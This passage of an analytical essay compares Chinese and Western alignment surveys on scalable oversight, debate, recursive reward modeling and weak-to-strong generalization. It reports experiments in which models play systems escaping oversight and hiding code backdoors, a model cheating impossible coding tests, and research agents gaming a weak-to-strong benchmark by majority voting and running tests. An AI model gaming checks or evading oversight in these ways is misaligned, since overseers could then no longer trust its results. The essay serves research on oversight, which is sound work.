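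The principle fits recursive reward modeling best, and Leike and colleagues state it as a formal assumption. For IDA, Christiano and colleagues instead assume that a person coordinating several copies of an agent does better than a single copy. One assumption can hold without the other. For example, an editor may recognise a good novel without being able to split the writing of it into separate questions.

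Leike and colleagues give an example where checking an answer is easier than finding one. The task is to find a round trip on a map of 60 towns joined by roads that visits every town exactly once. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible orders, and although good methods don't try them all, no known method is fast on every map. But if an agent proposes a route, anyone can check it in a few minutes by following its 60 roads and ticking off the towns.

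Now suppose the agent reports that no such trip exists. The user has no route to check, so checking the answer means solving the problem. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but say the user can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. That often works, but nobody knows how to give a short, checkable explanation of every correct "no" to this puzzle.

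Leike and colleagues use logic to describe how helpers extend what a user can check. In plain reward modeling, the agent looks for some work x that passes the user's test, written ∃x φ(x). With one helper, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that the work x has to survive every objection y. The helper finds the most damaging objection, and the user checks only whether that one succeeds. More layers of helpers allow longer alternations of "there is" and "for every", which is enough to express basically any formal statement that mathematicians care about. But if a helper misses the most damaging objection, the user approves the work for the wrong reason.

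*AI Alignment* acknowledges that evaluation is not always simpler than generation, and that when it isn't, splitting up tasks and adding AI help may be impossible. This point appears after the five frameworks, in a short separate discussion of weak-to-strong generalization.

### How errors build up

According to the survey, IDA, recursive reward modeling and debate also share a weakness in that mistakes may accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of IDA has a 0.98 probability of keeping an aligned system aligned, and that a misaligned system stays misaligned. The probability that the system is still aligned after n rounds is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 0.82 after ten rounds and 0.36 after fifty.

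This calculation assumes that every round carries the same risk, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Real rounds would share training data, methods and overseers with the same blind spots. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw decides every round, so a system that survives the first will survive all fifty, and the probability is 0.98 instead of 0.36. The risk could also grow as the gap in ability between the agents and the person widens. If the 0.98 fell by 0.001 each round, the probability after fifty rounds would be about 0.10.

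Leike and colleagues ask whether the process could correct itself, for example by training agents to look for one another's mistakes. In the same illustration, a check that catches and repairs 90% of failures as they happen would raise the fifty-round figure from 0.36 to 0.90, while one that catches only a third would raise it to 0.51. With no immediate check but a 10% chance of repairing a misaligned system in every later round, the probability would level off at about 0.83. Error correction can therefore matter more than slightly reducing the original failure rate.

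A checker that shares the blind spots of the system it checks won't catch much. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and help judge whether the next agent is safe. The agents may share weights and training data, so their errors may be correlated, and a hundred reassuring results that rest on one faulty assumption may be little better evidence than one. They argue that recursive reward modeling and debate may not work here because neither has a good way of combining correlated evidence.

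Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used measured win rates instead of a made-up 98%. They had language models play both an overseer and a system trying to escape oversight in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, hiding backdoors in code, and a wargame about an AI trying to break out of a company. From the results, they estimated how the overseer's odds of winning change with the gap in general ability between the two sides, measured in Elo, the chess rating system. They then multiplied the chances of success at each link of a hypothetical chain in which each overseen model becomes the next overseer.

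Adding links to the chain gives each model a smaller gap to oversee but creates more chances to fail. For some settings of the mathematical model, splitting the gap raised the probability of success from about 5% to about 95% (log odds of −3 to 3). A single step seems best when the game favours the system being overseen even if both sides are equally capable.

For a total gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the wargame. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who flips a coin would be right 50% of the time. This first attempt to quantify the problem gives discouraging results, though it still treats the steps as independent and uses models that deceived only because they were prompted to.

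### What later experiments found

Most of the recent experiments are about debate. In earlier experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but it helped less reliably when everyone had the same information. This left it unclear whether debate improves judgment or mainly gives the judge missing facts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics that few of them were likely to know well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%, which is modestly above it. When a single AI adviser argued for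 one answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes and giving some more weight than others did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative arguments about detective stories moved human judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

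Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two, using a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In these five pairs, which are too few to establish a rule, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken, summarising the objection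 as if it were evidence.

Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so the result seems to support the 2022 work on critiques more than it supports a long adversarial exchange.

Training is a harder test than judging finished transcripts, because the debaters have time to learn the judge's weaknesses. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one Gemini model played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The weaker judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, against 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% for a model trained with the real answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy with debate stayed at its peak as training continued, while accuracy without Bob fell. That difference matters more than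 the gain, because on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

Rebuttals helped here, unlike for Elasky and colleagues. When the team made the judge even weaker, it was fooled sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob offset this.

The result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake, the kind a weak judge most needs explained.

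Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the starting model in that experiment had nearly mastered the problems, and they think this is why Wells and others weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. That may be why the results differ, but the two experiments also used different models, data and training methods, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

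## How the Academy survey turns oversight into a search for automatic training signals

Researchers proposed amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In the Academy survey, Cao and colleagues look instead for training signals that need little human input. Human example answers and preference labels are expensive because they require careful, skilled annotators, and Cao and colleagues argue that this problem will get worse and that more money won't solve it.

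As models catch up with annotators, fewer people can write answers a model can learn from. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which models already produced better data than ordinary annotators, so developers have to hire more expensive experts and get less improvement from each label. Once models overtake the experts too, people can no longer reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Cao and colleagues therefore say the crucial task is to find a signal that can replace human preferences and will keep working as models improve.

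This argument combines two problems, the expense of human labels and the limited competence of the people who provide them. A cheap signal nearly as accurate as human labels would solve the problem of expense, but solving the problem of competence requires a signal that is better than the people it replaces, and someone has to check whether it is.

### What the authors mean by automated alignment

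Cao and colleagues define the goal of automated alignment as building scalable, high-quality alignment systems "with minimal human intervention". They say that people will still be involved.

A footnote narrows "alignment", the other half of the term, to post-training "rather than steering the models". The authors expect a model to keep becoming more helpful so that it can assist more with its own alignment. The introduction uses the ordinary, broader definition, but the footnote describes the survey better, because much of it covers training models to do mathematics, write code and use software tools.

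Under the footnote's definition, a model that gets better at algebra without new human labels is a success for automated alignment, even if it has also become better at writing false proofs that people accept.

### Four sources of training signals

The Academy survey sorts methods by where the training signal comes from. The first source is inductive bias, an assumption that guides what a model learns, such as that a confident answer is probably right. Suppose a model answers the same problem 11 times and gets 42 eight times. Developers can treat 42 as correct and train the model on the reasoning that led to it, even if nobody knows the real answer.

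Voting helps only if the model is usually right already. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time. With a 40% chance, that falls to about 25%, and training on the majority answer will make the model worse.

Another difficulty for Cao and colleagues is that post-training tends to make models overconfident. Models that have only learned to predict text can be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that the answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues say that a model's ability to judge its own work depends on calibration, so one round of training can damage the signal that the next round needs. They suggest making the model's sampling more random, or filtering out harmful self-labelled examples.

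Later experiments support this worry. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on agreement between several answers from rewards based on the model's certainty about each word it writes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested one reward of each kind on small models. With both rewards, a Llama model got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose, and a general-purpose Qwen model collapsed on science questions. Only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics stayed stable when rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer, but it collapsed after about 200 training steps when rewarded for certainty. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have still not settled when training without labels works.

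The second source is behavior imitation, in which one model learns to copy another that is already aligned. In 2023, for instance, Baolin Peng and others had GPT-4 answer a large set of machine-written instructions, then trained a smaller LLaMA model on the answers. No annotator had to write the answers, but the method still depended indirectly on human labels because OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4. Cao and colleagues note that the student also inherits the teacher's biases, and that the teacher's alignment limits the student's.

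Model feedback, the third source, means having a separate model evaluate the answers. This includes the reward models in ordinary RLHF. It also includes process verifiers, which check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. People can label the steps by hand, but this is slow, so some researchers estimate the labels by sampling:

1. Take a partly finished solution to a problem whose final answer is known.
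2. Have a model finish it several times from that point.
3. Score the latest step by how often the model reaches the right answer.

If six of eight attempts succeed after step three but only one of eight after step four, the mistake is probably in step four. Nobody has to read the steps to calculate this score, though the correct final answer must be known. The score also measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct, so a false step that the model usually recovers from will get a high score.

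The fourth source is environment feedback. The clearest example is a computer program, which developers can run against a set of tests. A function that sorts most lists but crashes on an empty one will fail a test that uses an empty list. The tests give a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the code, but it covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

The survey's sources of automatic training signals also include robots acting in simulated rooms, language models playing out social situations, and members of the public proposing principles for an AI system to follow. Asking the public is hardly automatic, but it is included because one principle can guide a model's answers to thousands of questions, whereas an ordinary preference label covers one pair of answers. Cao and colleagues warn that the projects asking the public have involved thousands of people at most,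 and that simulated environments leave out much of the real world's complexity.

All four sources can save a lot of human work, but most of the examples still need people to supply something, such as an aligned teacher, an answer key, a set of tests or a list of principles.

### Where amplification and debate ended up

The Academy survey treats iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as an inductive bias called "task decomposition", the assumption that a model can split a hard problem into pieces, give them to copies of itself and merge the results. Cao and colleagues consider IDA a promising route to scalable oversight because some labels are very slow to collect. They give the example of the task "peer-review this survey", for which a label can take months.

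In the original proposal, a person supervised the splitting. Cao and colleagues think the process can probably start "without much human oversight", because models can already estimate their own confidence, judge answers and learn from examples in a prompt. They cite an experiment in which language models improved at adding large numbers by first working out answers step by step, then learning to give those answers directly.

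This changes the purpose of IDA, because in the version by Christiano and colleagues a person supplied the standard for a good answer. Without that person, the loop might still make a model better at addition, because sums are either right or wrong. But for a question like whether a city should demolish a neighbourhood to build a railway, the standard would come from the values the model already had.

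The authors have three doubts about IDA, none of which is about losing the human standard:

- Splitting up the problem may be the hardest part of solving it. A mathematician who knows which smaller results would prove a theorem may already have done most of the work, so handing out the pieces would save little.
- Errors may accumulate as the copies pass their results along.
- Some tasks can't run in parallel. If a 100-hour job includes 40 hours of steps that each depend on the one before, a thousand copies will still take 40 hours. The authors think this is a minor problem because language models work so quickly.

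The Academy survey cites partial successes in summarising books and fixing bugs in complex code, but says the underlying assumptions are difficult to prove or disprove and calls for more experiments.

Debate becomes a form of self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. Cao and colleagues compare debate to Go. Even an expert may not know who is winning halfway through a game, but a beginner can usually tell who has won at the end. A good debate might likewise let anyone judge a question that was at first too hard for even experts to judge.

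The comparison between debate and Go assumes that the winner of a debate can be determined reliably, which needs to be proved. The rules of Go determine the score of a finished game, but a debate can end with neither side able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument, as happened in the experiments on obfuscated arguments.

The survey groups debate with other games for language models. In one, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a balloon. In another, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word, and models trained on this game also got better at general reasoning. That helps someone training a model, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular answer is true. Cao and colleagues also warn that adversarial self-play could make agents more deceptive and persuasive.

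In its discussion of self-play, the Academy survey also describes a simpler arrangement, in which one model generates answers and another judges them. If the judge stays the same while the generator trains, the generator can learn to exploit it. The survey calls improving the two together "a crucial problem". Kenton and colleagues later saw this kind of exploitation in their experiment with a fixed judge.

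Cao and colleagues never name recursive reward modeling or cite the 2018 paper on it by Leike and colleagues. They cover parts of the method, including reward models and the use of AI critiques, but not the loop in which each trained agent helps a person evaluate the next one. Their conclusion does describe OpenAI's Superalignment plan as moving human effort from generating alignment research to evaluating it.

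### Weak-to-strong generalization

A model can't imitate a stronger aligned model when none exists. Cao and colleagues therefore call the reverse arrangement, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, "one of the most promising directions" for automated scalable oversight. They use the same phrase about inductive bias, so they don't clearly rank one above the other.

The best-known experiments are by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and wanted to study how people might supervise superhuman models before any existed. So they let a small model play the part of the person and a large model play the part of the superhuman system:

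1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

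If the weak teacher model gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 0.75. On at least 15 of every 100 questions, the student must have been right where the teacher was wrong. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0. Later papers, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same steps and formula.

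PGR doesn't measure how large the gap was. Scores of 76%, 79% and 80% also give 0.75, although this student is only three points better than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues expected the method to work because a large model may already be able to do the task, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task it is. They tested the method on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million.

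| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Using models of intermediate size as a chain of teachers |
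| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences |

The last row matters most for alignment because it covers tests of reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Their most successful change was to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

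Loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's prediction, w is the weak teacher's label, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. Cross-entropy (CE) measures how far a prediction is from a target, and α sets how much weight the student's own rounded prediction gets. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.1, which rounds to 0. Plain training moves the student towards 0.7, so it learns to predict yes. With α at 0.5, the target drops to 0.35, and the student can keep predicting no.

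With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the formula treats the student's confidence as a sign of correctness even when the student is wrong, the same assumption behind majority voting. On some question sets, it helped little or made performance worse.

It is partly unclear why the student doesn't simply copy its teacher. With unlimited data and plain training, it should learn to reproduce every mistake, and PGR should fall to zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's performance often rose and then started to drop before it had seen all the training data once. Yet larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones.

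*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains some of this mathematically. The weak model needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and the strong model shouldn't train on the weak model's labels for too long. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least the amount they disagree.

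Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Their large models had no special practice at imitating small models, but a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it might reproduce human mistakes more easily. The large models had also been trained on human writing about many of the test topics. Superhuman knowledge may not be written down anywhere, so it could be harder to draw out.

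They also treated weak-to-strong generalization as a complement to scalable oversight. In their terms, scalable oversight improves the supervision, while weak-to-strong generalization gets a model to do better than its supervision. Cao and colleagues counted weak-to-strong generalization as part of scalable oversight, so a later paper that uses the term "scalable oversight" may be following either convention.

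The Academy survey acknowledges that nobody knows why weak-to-strong methods succeed or whether they need special conditions. Most of these methods also need a "weak" model that is sufficiently aligned, and the existing theory applies only to limited cases.

### Why any of this should work

Cao and colleagues devote a chapter to the mechanisms behind these methods, starting with what post-training does to a model. One answer, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that post-training mainly teaches it what style and format to use in its answers. The evidence for this includes good results from training on very few examples, and a comparison showing that post-training mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words.

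Five of the survey's authors had already contributed to this evidence. In a paper from early 2024, Mengjie Ren, Boxi Cao and others found that training a model on facts that conflicted with its existing knowledge brought little benefit and sometimes did harm. They also cite contrary evidence that training on a specialised subject can improve performance in it, and they leave open what happens in mathematics and coding.

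If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why weak labels can be enough, because they only have to bring out what the model already knows. But it is hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that inductive biases could let models keep improving beyond the limits of human knowledge, since a method that only brings out existing knowledge will eventually run out of it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites more recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen what a model can already do, unless developers get the model to explore more widely.

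Researchers disagree about whether and why a model's feedback on its own answers helps. Some think models have knowledge that they can use to criticise an answer but not to produce one. Others think the ability to judge answers is a by-product of learning to follow instructions. A third group doubts that the ability is real, and the survey reports that models sometimes do worse on reasoning problems after correcting themselves. AI judges can also favour longer answers, their own answers, or answers in a particular position.

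Cao and colleagues observe that self-correction raises performance only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and can repair 30% of its wrong answers, which adds nine points. Its overall accuracy improves only if it spoils fewer than about 13% of its right answers. A more accurate model needs more reliable self-criticism. If it starts at 90%, the same repair rate adds three points, and the limit falls to about 3%.

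They have less to offer on their last question, why weak-to-strong generalization is possible. They collect examples of models generalizing from a few written principles to good behavior, from weak labels to stronger performance, and from easy tasks to hard ones. They attribute this to the impressive generalization of models trained on huge amounts of text, which mostly restates what they want to explain. They seem to recognize this, because they go on to ask why current models generalize so much better than earlier ones and where the limits are.

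### The research the authors asked for

The requests are scattered through the Academy survey. The ones closest to oversight are:

- Measure how well models judge, critique and refine answers, and find out which training data produces these abilities.
- Test whether the abilities survive on kinds of tasks that the models have not trained on. The authors connect this directly to scalable oversight, where nobody can supervise the new tasks.
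- Check that self-correction helps in fair experiments, since some reported gains may come from using a stronger model or from access to the correct answers.
- Build process verifiers automatically, and use written critiques during training as well as for improving finished answers.
- Run more experiments on task decomposition, and improve judges alongside the models they judge.
- Develop theory, more robust training and the use of several teachers for weak-to-strong alignment.
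- Find out what post-training changes in areas such as coding and mathematics, and what models can and can't generalise.

Later work that meets some of these requests is poor evidence of the survey's influence. The survey cites papers that built process verifiers from automatically generated data, so that work began before the survey recommended it. A later paper would be better evidence if it tested whether critique ability generalizes to unfamiliar tasks and explained why this matters in the survey's terms.

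### Does replacing human labels solve the problem?

Replacing human labels can make supervision much cheaper, but when people can no longer judge the work, it may also remove evidence of a problem. When two annotators disagree about a proof, they at least show that it is hard to judge, whereas a reward model gives the proof a single score whether or not it is hard to judge.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a related objection. They discuss AI agents that do alignment research, not automated alignment in the Academy survey's sense, but much of their reasoning applies to both. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks, such as spotting a bus in a photograph, are easy to supervise. The dangerous ones are those that humans systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about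 the safety of another.

If developers train on human approval in those cases, the surviving errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Developers could instead train on something easier to check and hope that the model generalises, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure whether it has without being able to evaluate the original task. In most sciences, researchers can try an idea and correct it when it fails, but wrongly judging a powerful system safe could cause serious harm before anyone finds the mistake.

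The survey's four sources of training signals work best on clearly defined tasks, but even there a signal can be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when developers gave it impossible coding tasks.

Cao and colleagues reply briefly that human oversight "remains crucial" to keep AI systems within ethical boundaries and social norms as they become more autonomous. This answers the problem of expense well, because people could write the principles and inspect a sample of the results instead of labelling everything. It answers the problem of competence less well, because the survey opens by arguing that people will become unable to judge the answers and doesn't explain how the same people will recognise a failure in a system trained without them. Cao and colleagues also ask for tests of critique ability on unfamiliar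 tasks, which could help provided the researchers running them know the right answers.

The survey's account of what AI agents can do is out of date. It said in 2024 that they still struggled with tasks that take people several hours, and mentioned AI systems doing alignment research independently only as a very optimistic projection. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalization for a combined 800 hours over five days. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

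The agents' best method also did well on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on code, with 0.47. These models were small, however, and Wen and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account, that one of the agents' top methods improved a much larger production model by only half a point, which could have been chance. By August 2026, Anthropic had agents devising post-training methods to reduce deception and other alignment failures, so the two meanings of "automated alignment" had begun to overlap.

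The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. On the coding problems, an agent found that it could run the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Anthropic disqualified both results.

Yet majority voting and running code are also two of the Academy survey's main examples of automatic training signals. Both are often good ways to get right answers. They counted as cheating here because the researchers wanted to know whether a strong model could learn from a weak teacher, and a model could use these methods to score well without learning from the teacher.

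PGR has a similar limitation, because calculating it requires the correct labels. Wen and colleagues kept those labels on a server, where the agents could query for a score but couldn't read the labels themselves. A task that nobody can judge would have no such labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used correct labels only to study and evaluate their methods. The best evidence for weak-to-strong generalization therefore comes from tasks where people could have supervised the strong model themselves.

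## How the two surveys compare with each other and with other surveys of the time

The Peking University and Chinese Academy of Sciences surveys start from the same concern about human judgment and review many of the same methods, but they recommend different next steps.

| | Peking University survey | Academy survey |
|---|---|---|
| What alignment means | Making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values | The same in the introduction, but in practice the post-training of language models |
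| Who supervises | People, with AI help, backed by testers and regulators | Mainly the model itself, other models or the environment, with as little human work as possible |
| Amplification (IDA) | One of five scalable oversight frameworks | An inductive bias called task decomposition, which may need little human oversight |
| Recursive reward modeling (RRM) | One of the five frameworks | Never named, though reward models and AI critiques appear |
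| Debate | One of the five frameworks, with a human judge | A form of self-play that improves the model |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A short discussion outside the five frameworks | One of the most promising directions, under behavior imitation |
| Governance | One of the four main divisions | No chapter |
| Next steps | Learn human intent from richer feedback, build trustworthy tools for assurance, and decide which values to instill and how | Test how well models judge and critique, run more experiments on task decomposition, and develop theory for weak-to-strong methods |

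### Keeping control, or keeping the training going

The Peking University survey is mainly about how people can stay in control of a system that knows more than they do, while Cao and colleagues' survey is mainly about how a developer can keep training a model when people can no longer label its answers.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to plan cancer treatment, and the plans have become too complex for any doctor to assess. A team that followed the Peking University survey would give the doctors AI assistants, test the model for bad behavior, bring in outside auditors and make sure staff could always overrule it. If the doctors still couldn't assess the plans, the team would have a reason to stop. A team that followed the Academy survey would look for a training signal other than the doctors' judgment. It might train the model on the plans it proposes most often, have it imitate a model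 that is already aligned, or score the plans on simulated patients. This team would treat the doctors' inability to assess the plans as a reason to change the signal, and could continue training.

In the Academy survey, Cao and colleagues sum up their inductive-bias methods in one rule: "Heuristically transform test-time computation into the model's alignment." A developer lets the model spend extra computation on a question, such as by sampling 20 answers or splitting up the problem, and then trains it to give the better result directly. These methods replace much of the human work with computation.

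Cao and colleagues also imagine AI systems that revise their own alignment rules as they learn. In the Peking University survey's cycle, the requirements change too, but through testing, monitoring and governance. This may be the sharpest disagreement between the two teams, though Cao and colleagues mention the idea only briefly, just before they insist that human oversight remains crucial.

The two teams are much closer on AI feedback. It comes first among the Peking University survey's five oversight frameworks, and the survey recommends it partly because it needs "minimal human intervention", the phrase Cao and colleagues use to define automated alignment.

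The two surveys differ more clearly on governance. In its table of research directions, the Peking University survey gives every kind of governance a primary mark for all four RICE objectives, which no technical method receives. The marks reflect a judgment about what each direction is for, not a measurement of how well it works. The survey also describes a problem that better supervision can't solve. A careful company may want to slow down and test its systems but fear that its rivals will overtake it, so keeping every developer to the same safety standards may take national and international rules. Cao and colleagues mention governance as something that automated alignment could improve.

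### A survey from Tianjin came first

Chinese researchers could learn about scalable oversight from sources other than these two surveys. In September 2023, a month before the Peking University survey appeared, a team at Tianjin University reviewed the subject at length in *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that scalable oversight was "widely considered" the most promising way to align systems that exceed human abilities, but cited only Anthropic for this. They added that the research was in its infancy and that many of the proposals were unverified.

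Shen and colleagues divide oversight methods by the difficulty of the tasks they can supervise. What they call non-recursive oversight, which includes RLHF, relies on judgments people can make alone. In scalable oversight, weak overseers supervise hard tasks through signals that are easy to judge. Shen and colleagues cover IDA, RRM and debate, along with two ideas that are not among the Peking University survey's five frameworks.

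Evan Hubinger proposed market making in 2020 as a variant of debate. A model called the market predicts what a person will answer after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, looks for the argument that will change this prediction most. After several rounds, the person reads the adversary's arguments and gives her answer, which developers use to train the market. Once the prediction stops changing, it should already account for every argument the adversary could make. But because the market predicts what a person will believe, a false argument that she can't refute will change the prediction just as a true one would.

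The other idea, from Lukas Fluri and others, is to check whether a model's answers are consistent. The men's 100-metre record can only stay the same or fall, so if a model predicts 9.5 seconds for 2035 and 9.6 for 2040, anyone can tell that at least one prediction is wrong without knowing either answer. But such checks miss many errors. A model that predicts 9.5 seconds for 2035 and 5 seconds for 2040 would pass.

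Shen and colleagues list three assumptions behind scalable oversight: that tasks can be split into pieces and done in parallel, that people can tell what a model intends, and that evaluating work is easier than producing it. They question the first by pointing out that sorting a list always involves some steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Their worry about intentions is more serious, because IDA, RRM and debate all rely on models to help people judge other models, and a model that hides its aims could give bad help.

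The surveys' summaries aren't always reliable. They describe sandwiching as giving a hard task to an expert, but Bowman and colleagues gave the tasks to non-experts.

The Tianjin survey, by Shen and colleagues, kept the division into outer and inner alignment that the Peking University survey replaced a month later, and it has no chapter on governance. It lists scalable oversight and, under a separate heading, "automated LLM alignment" among its future directions. A Chinese survey had therefore named the main topics of both later surveys by September 2023, although it may have used "automated" in a different sense. Elsewhere it discusses OpenAI's plan to build automated alignment researchers.

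The Tianjin and Peking University surveys came out so close together that neither is likely to be a source for the other. Both teams had probably read the same English-language papers. Shen and colleagues also had a similar aim of bringing alignment researchers together with people working to make language models more capable.

The Academy survey appeared late enough to build on the Peking University survey, but it takes little of its structure from the earlier paper. Its four sources of training signals don't follow the Peking University survey's alignment cycle or four objectives. In their introduction, Cao and colleagues cite a 2023 work by Ji and others, probably the Peking University survey, in a list of papers showing that alignment has become a popular topic.

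### The same methods under different headings

*On the Essence and Prospect*, a 2024 survey of alignment methods for "big models" from Microsoft Research Asia and co-authors, cites three methods that Shen and colleagues class as non-recursive oversight. In these methods, developers train a model on a series of edits that repair a bad answer, on successive answers paired with feedback, or on conversations between models in a simulated society.

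Surveys classify the simulated society differently. Shen and colleagues group it with the methods that stop working when people can no longer judge the results. Cao and colleagues count social simulation as environment feedback, one of the signals they hope can be used instead at that point.

Constitutional AI, the method by Yuntao Bai and others that relies on written principles, falls into a different category in each survey. Shen and colleagues classify it as a branch of scalable oversight, while the Peking University survey puts it under RLxF. Cao and colleagues treat it as an inductive bias, because it relies on the model's ability to judge itself. A count of Chinese papers on scalable oversight would therefore depend on which survey's categories were used.

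By December 2024, five researchers had brought many of these methods together under OpenAI's term "superalignment". Four were at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, sort scalable oversight into three types:

- In decomposition, people or models break a hard task into easier ones. This type includes both IDA and RRM.
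- In AI feedback, a powerful model supplies labels and critiques according to principles that people have written.
- In debate, AI agents argue over the best answer, while people set the rules and make the final choice.

Huang and colleagues treat weak-to-strong generalization as a separate problem, as Burns and colleagues had done at OpenAI, and add evaluation as another. They propose a system with three parts. An attacker writes queries meant to expose a model's weaknesses, a critic comments on the model's answers, and the model, called the learner, uses the comments to improve. Human experts supervise only a small share of the cases. This is close to the Academy survey's approach, but the system also includes a deliberate search for failures, which would count as assurance in the Peking University survey.

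Huang and colleagues define superalignment as learning from "noisy-labeled" data in a scalable way, when the task is too complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than the experts. "Noisy" makes the problem sound easier than it is. If annotators mislabel 20% of proofs completely at random, every kind of proof still gets the right label four times out of five, so a model with enough examples can learn the correct rule. But if the 20% are all the proofs with a mistake after page three, because the annotators never read that far, the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that noise is harder to handle in language models than in simple classification, since it can affect a single word, a passage or a whole answer. But that difficulty concerns where the errors are, and annotators would still miss the late mistakes even if every label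 applied to a whole proof.

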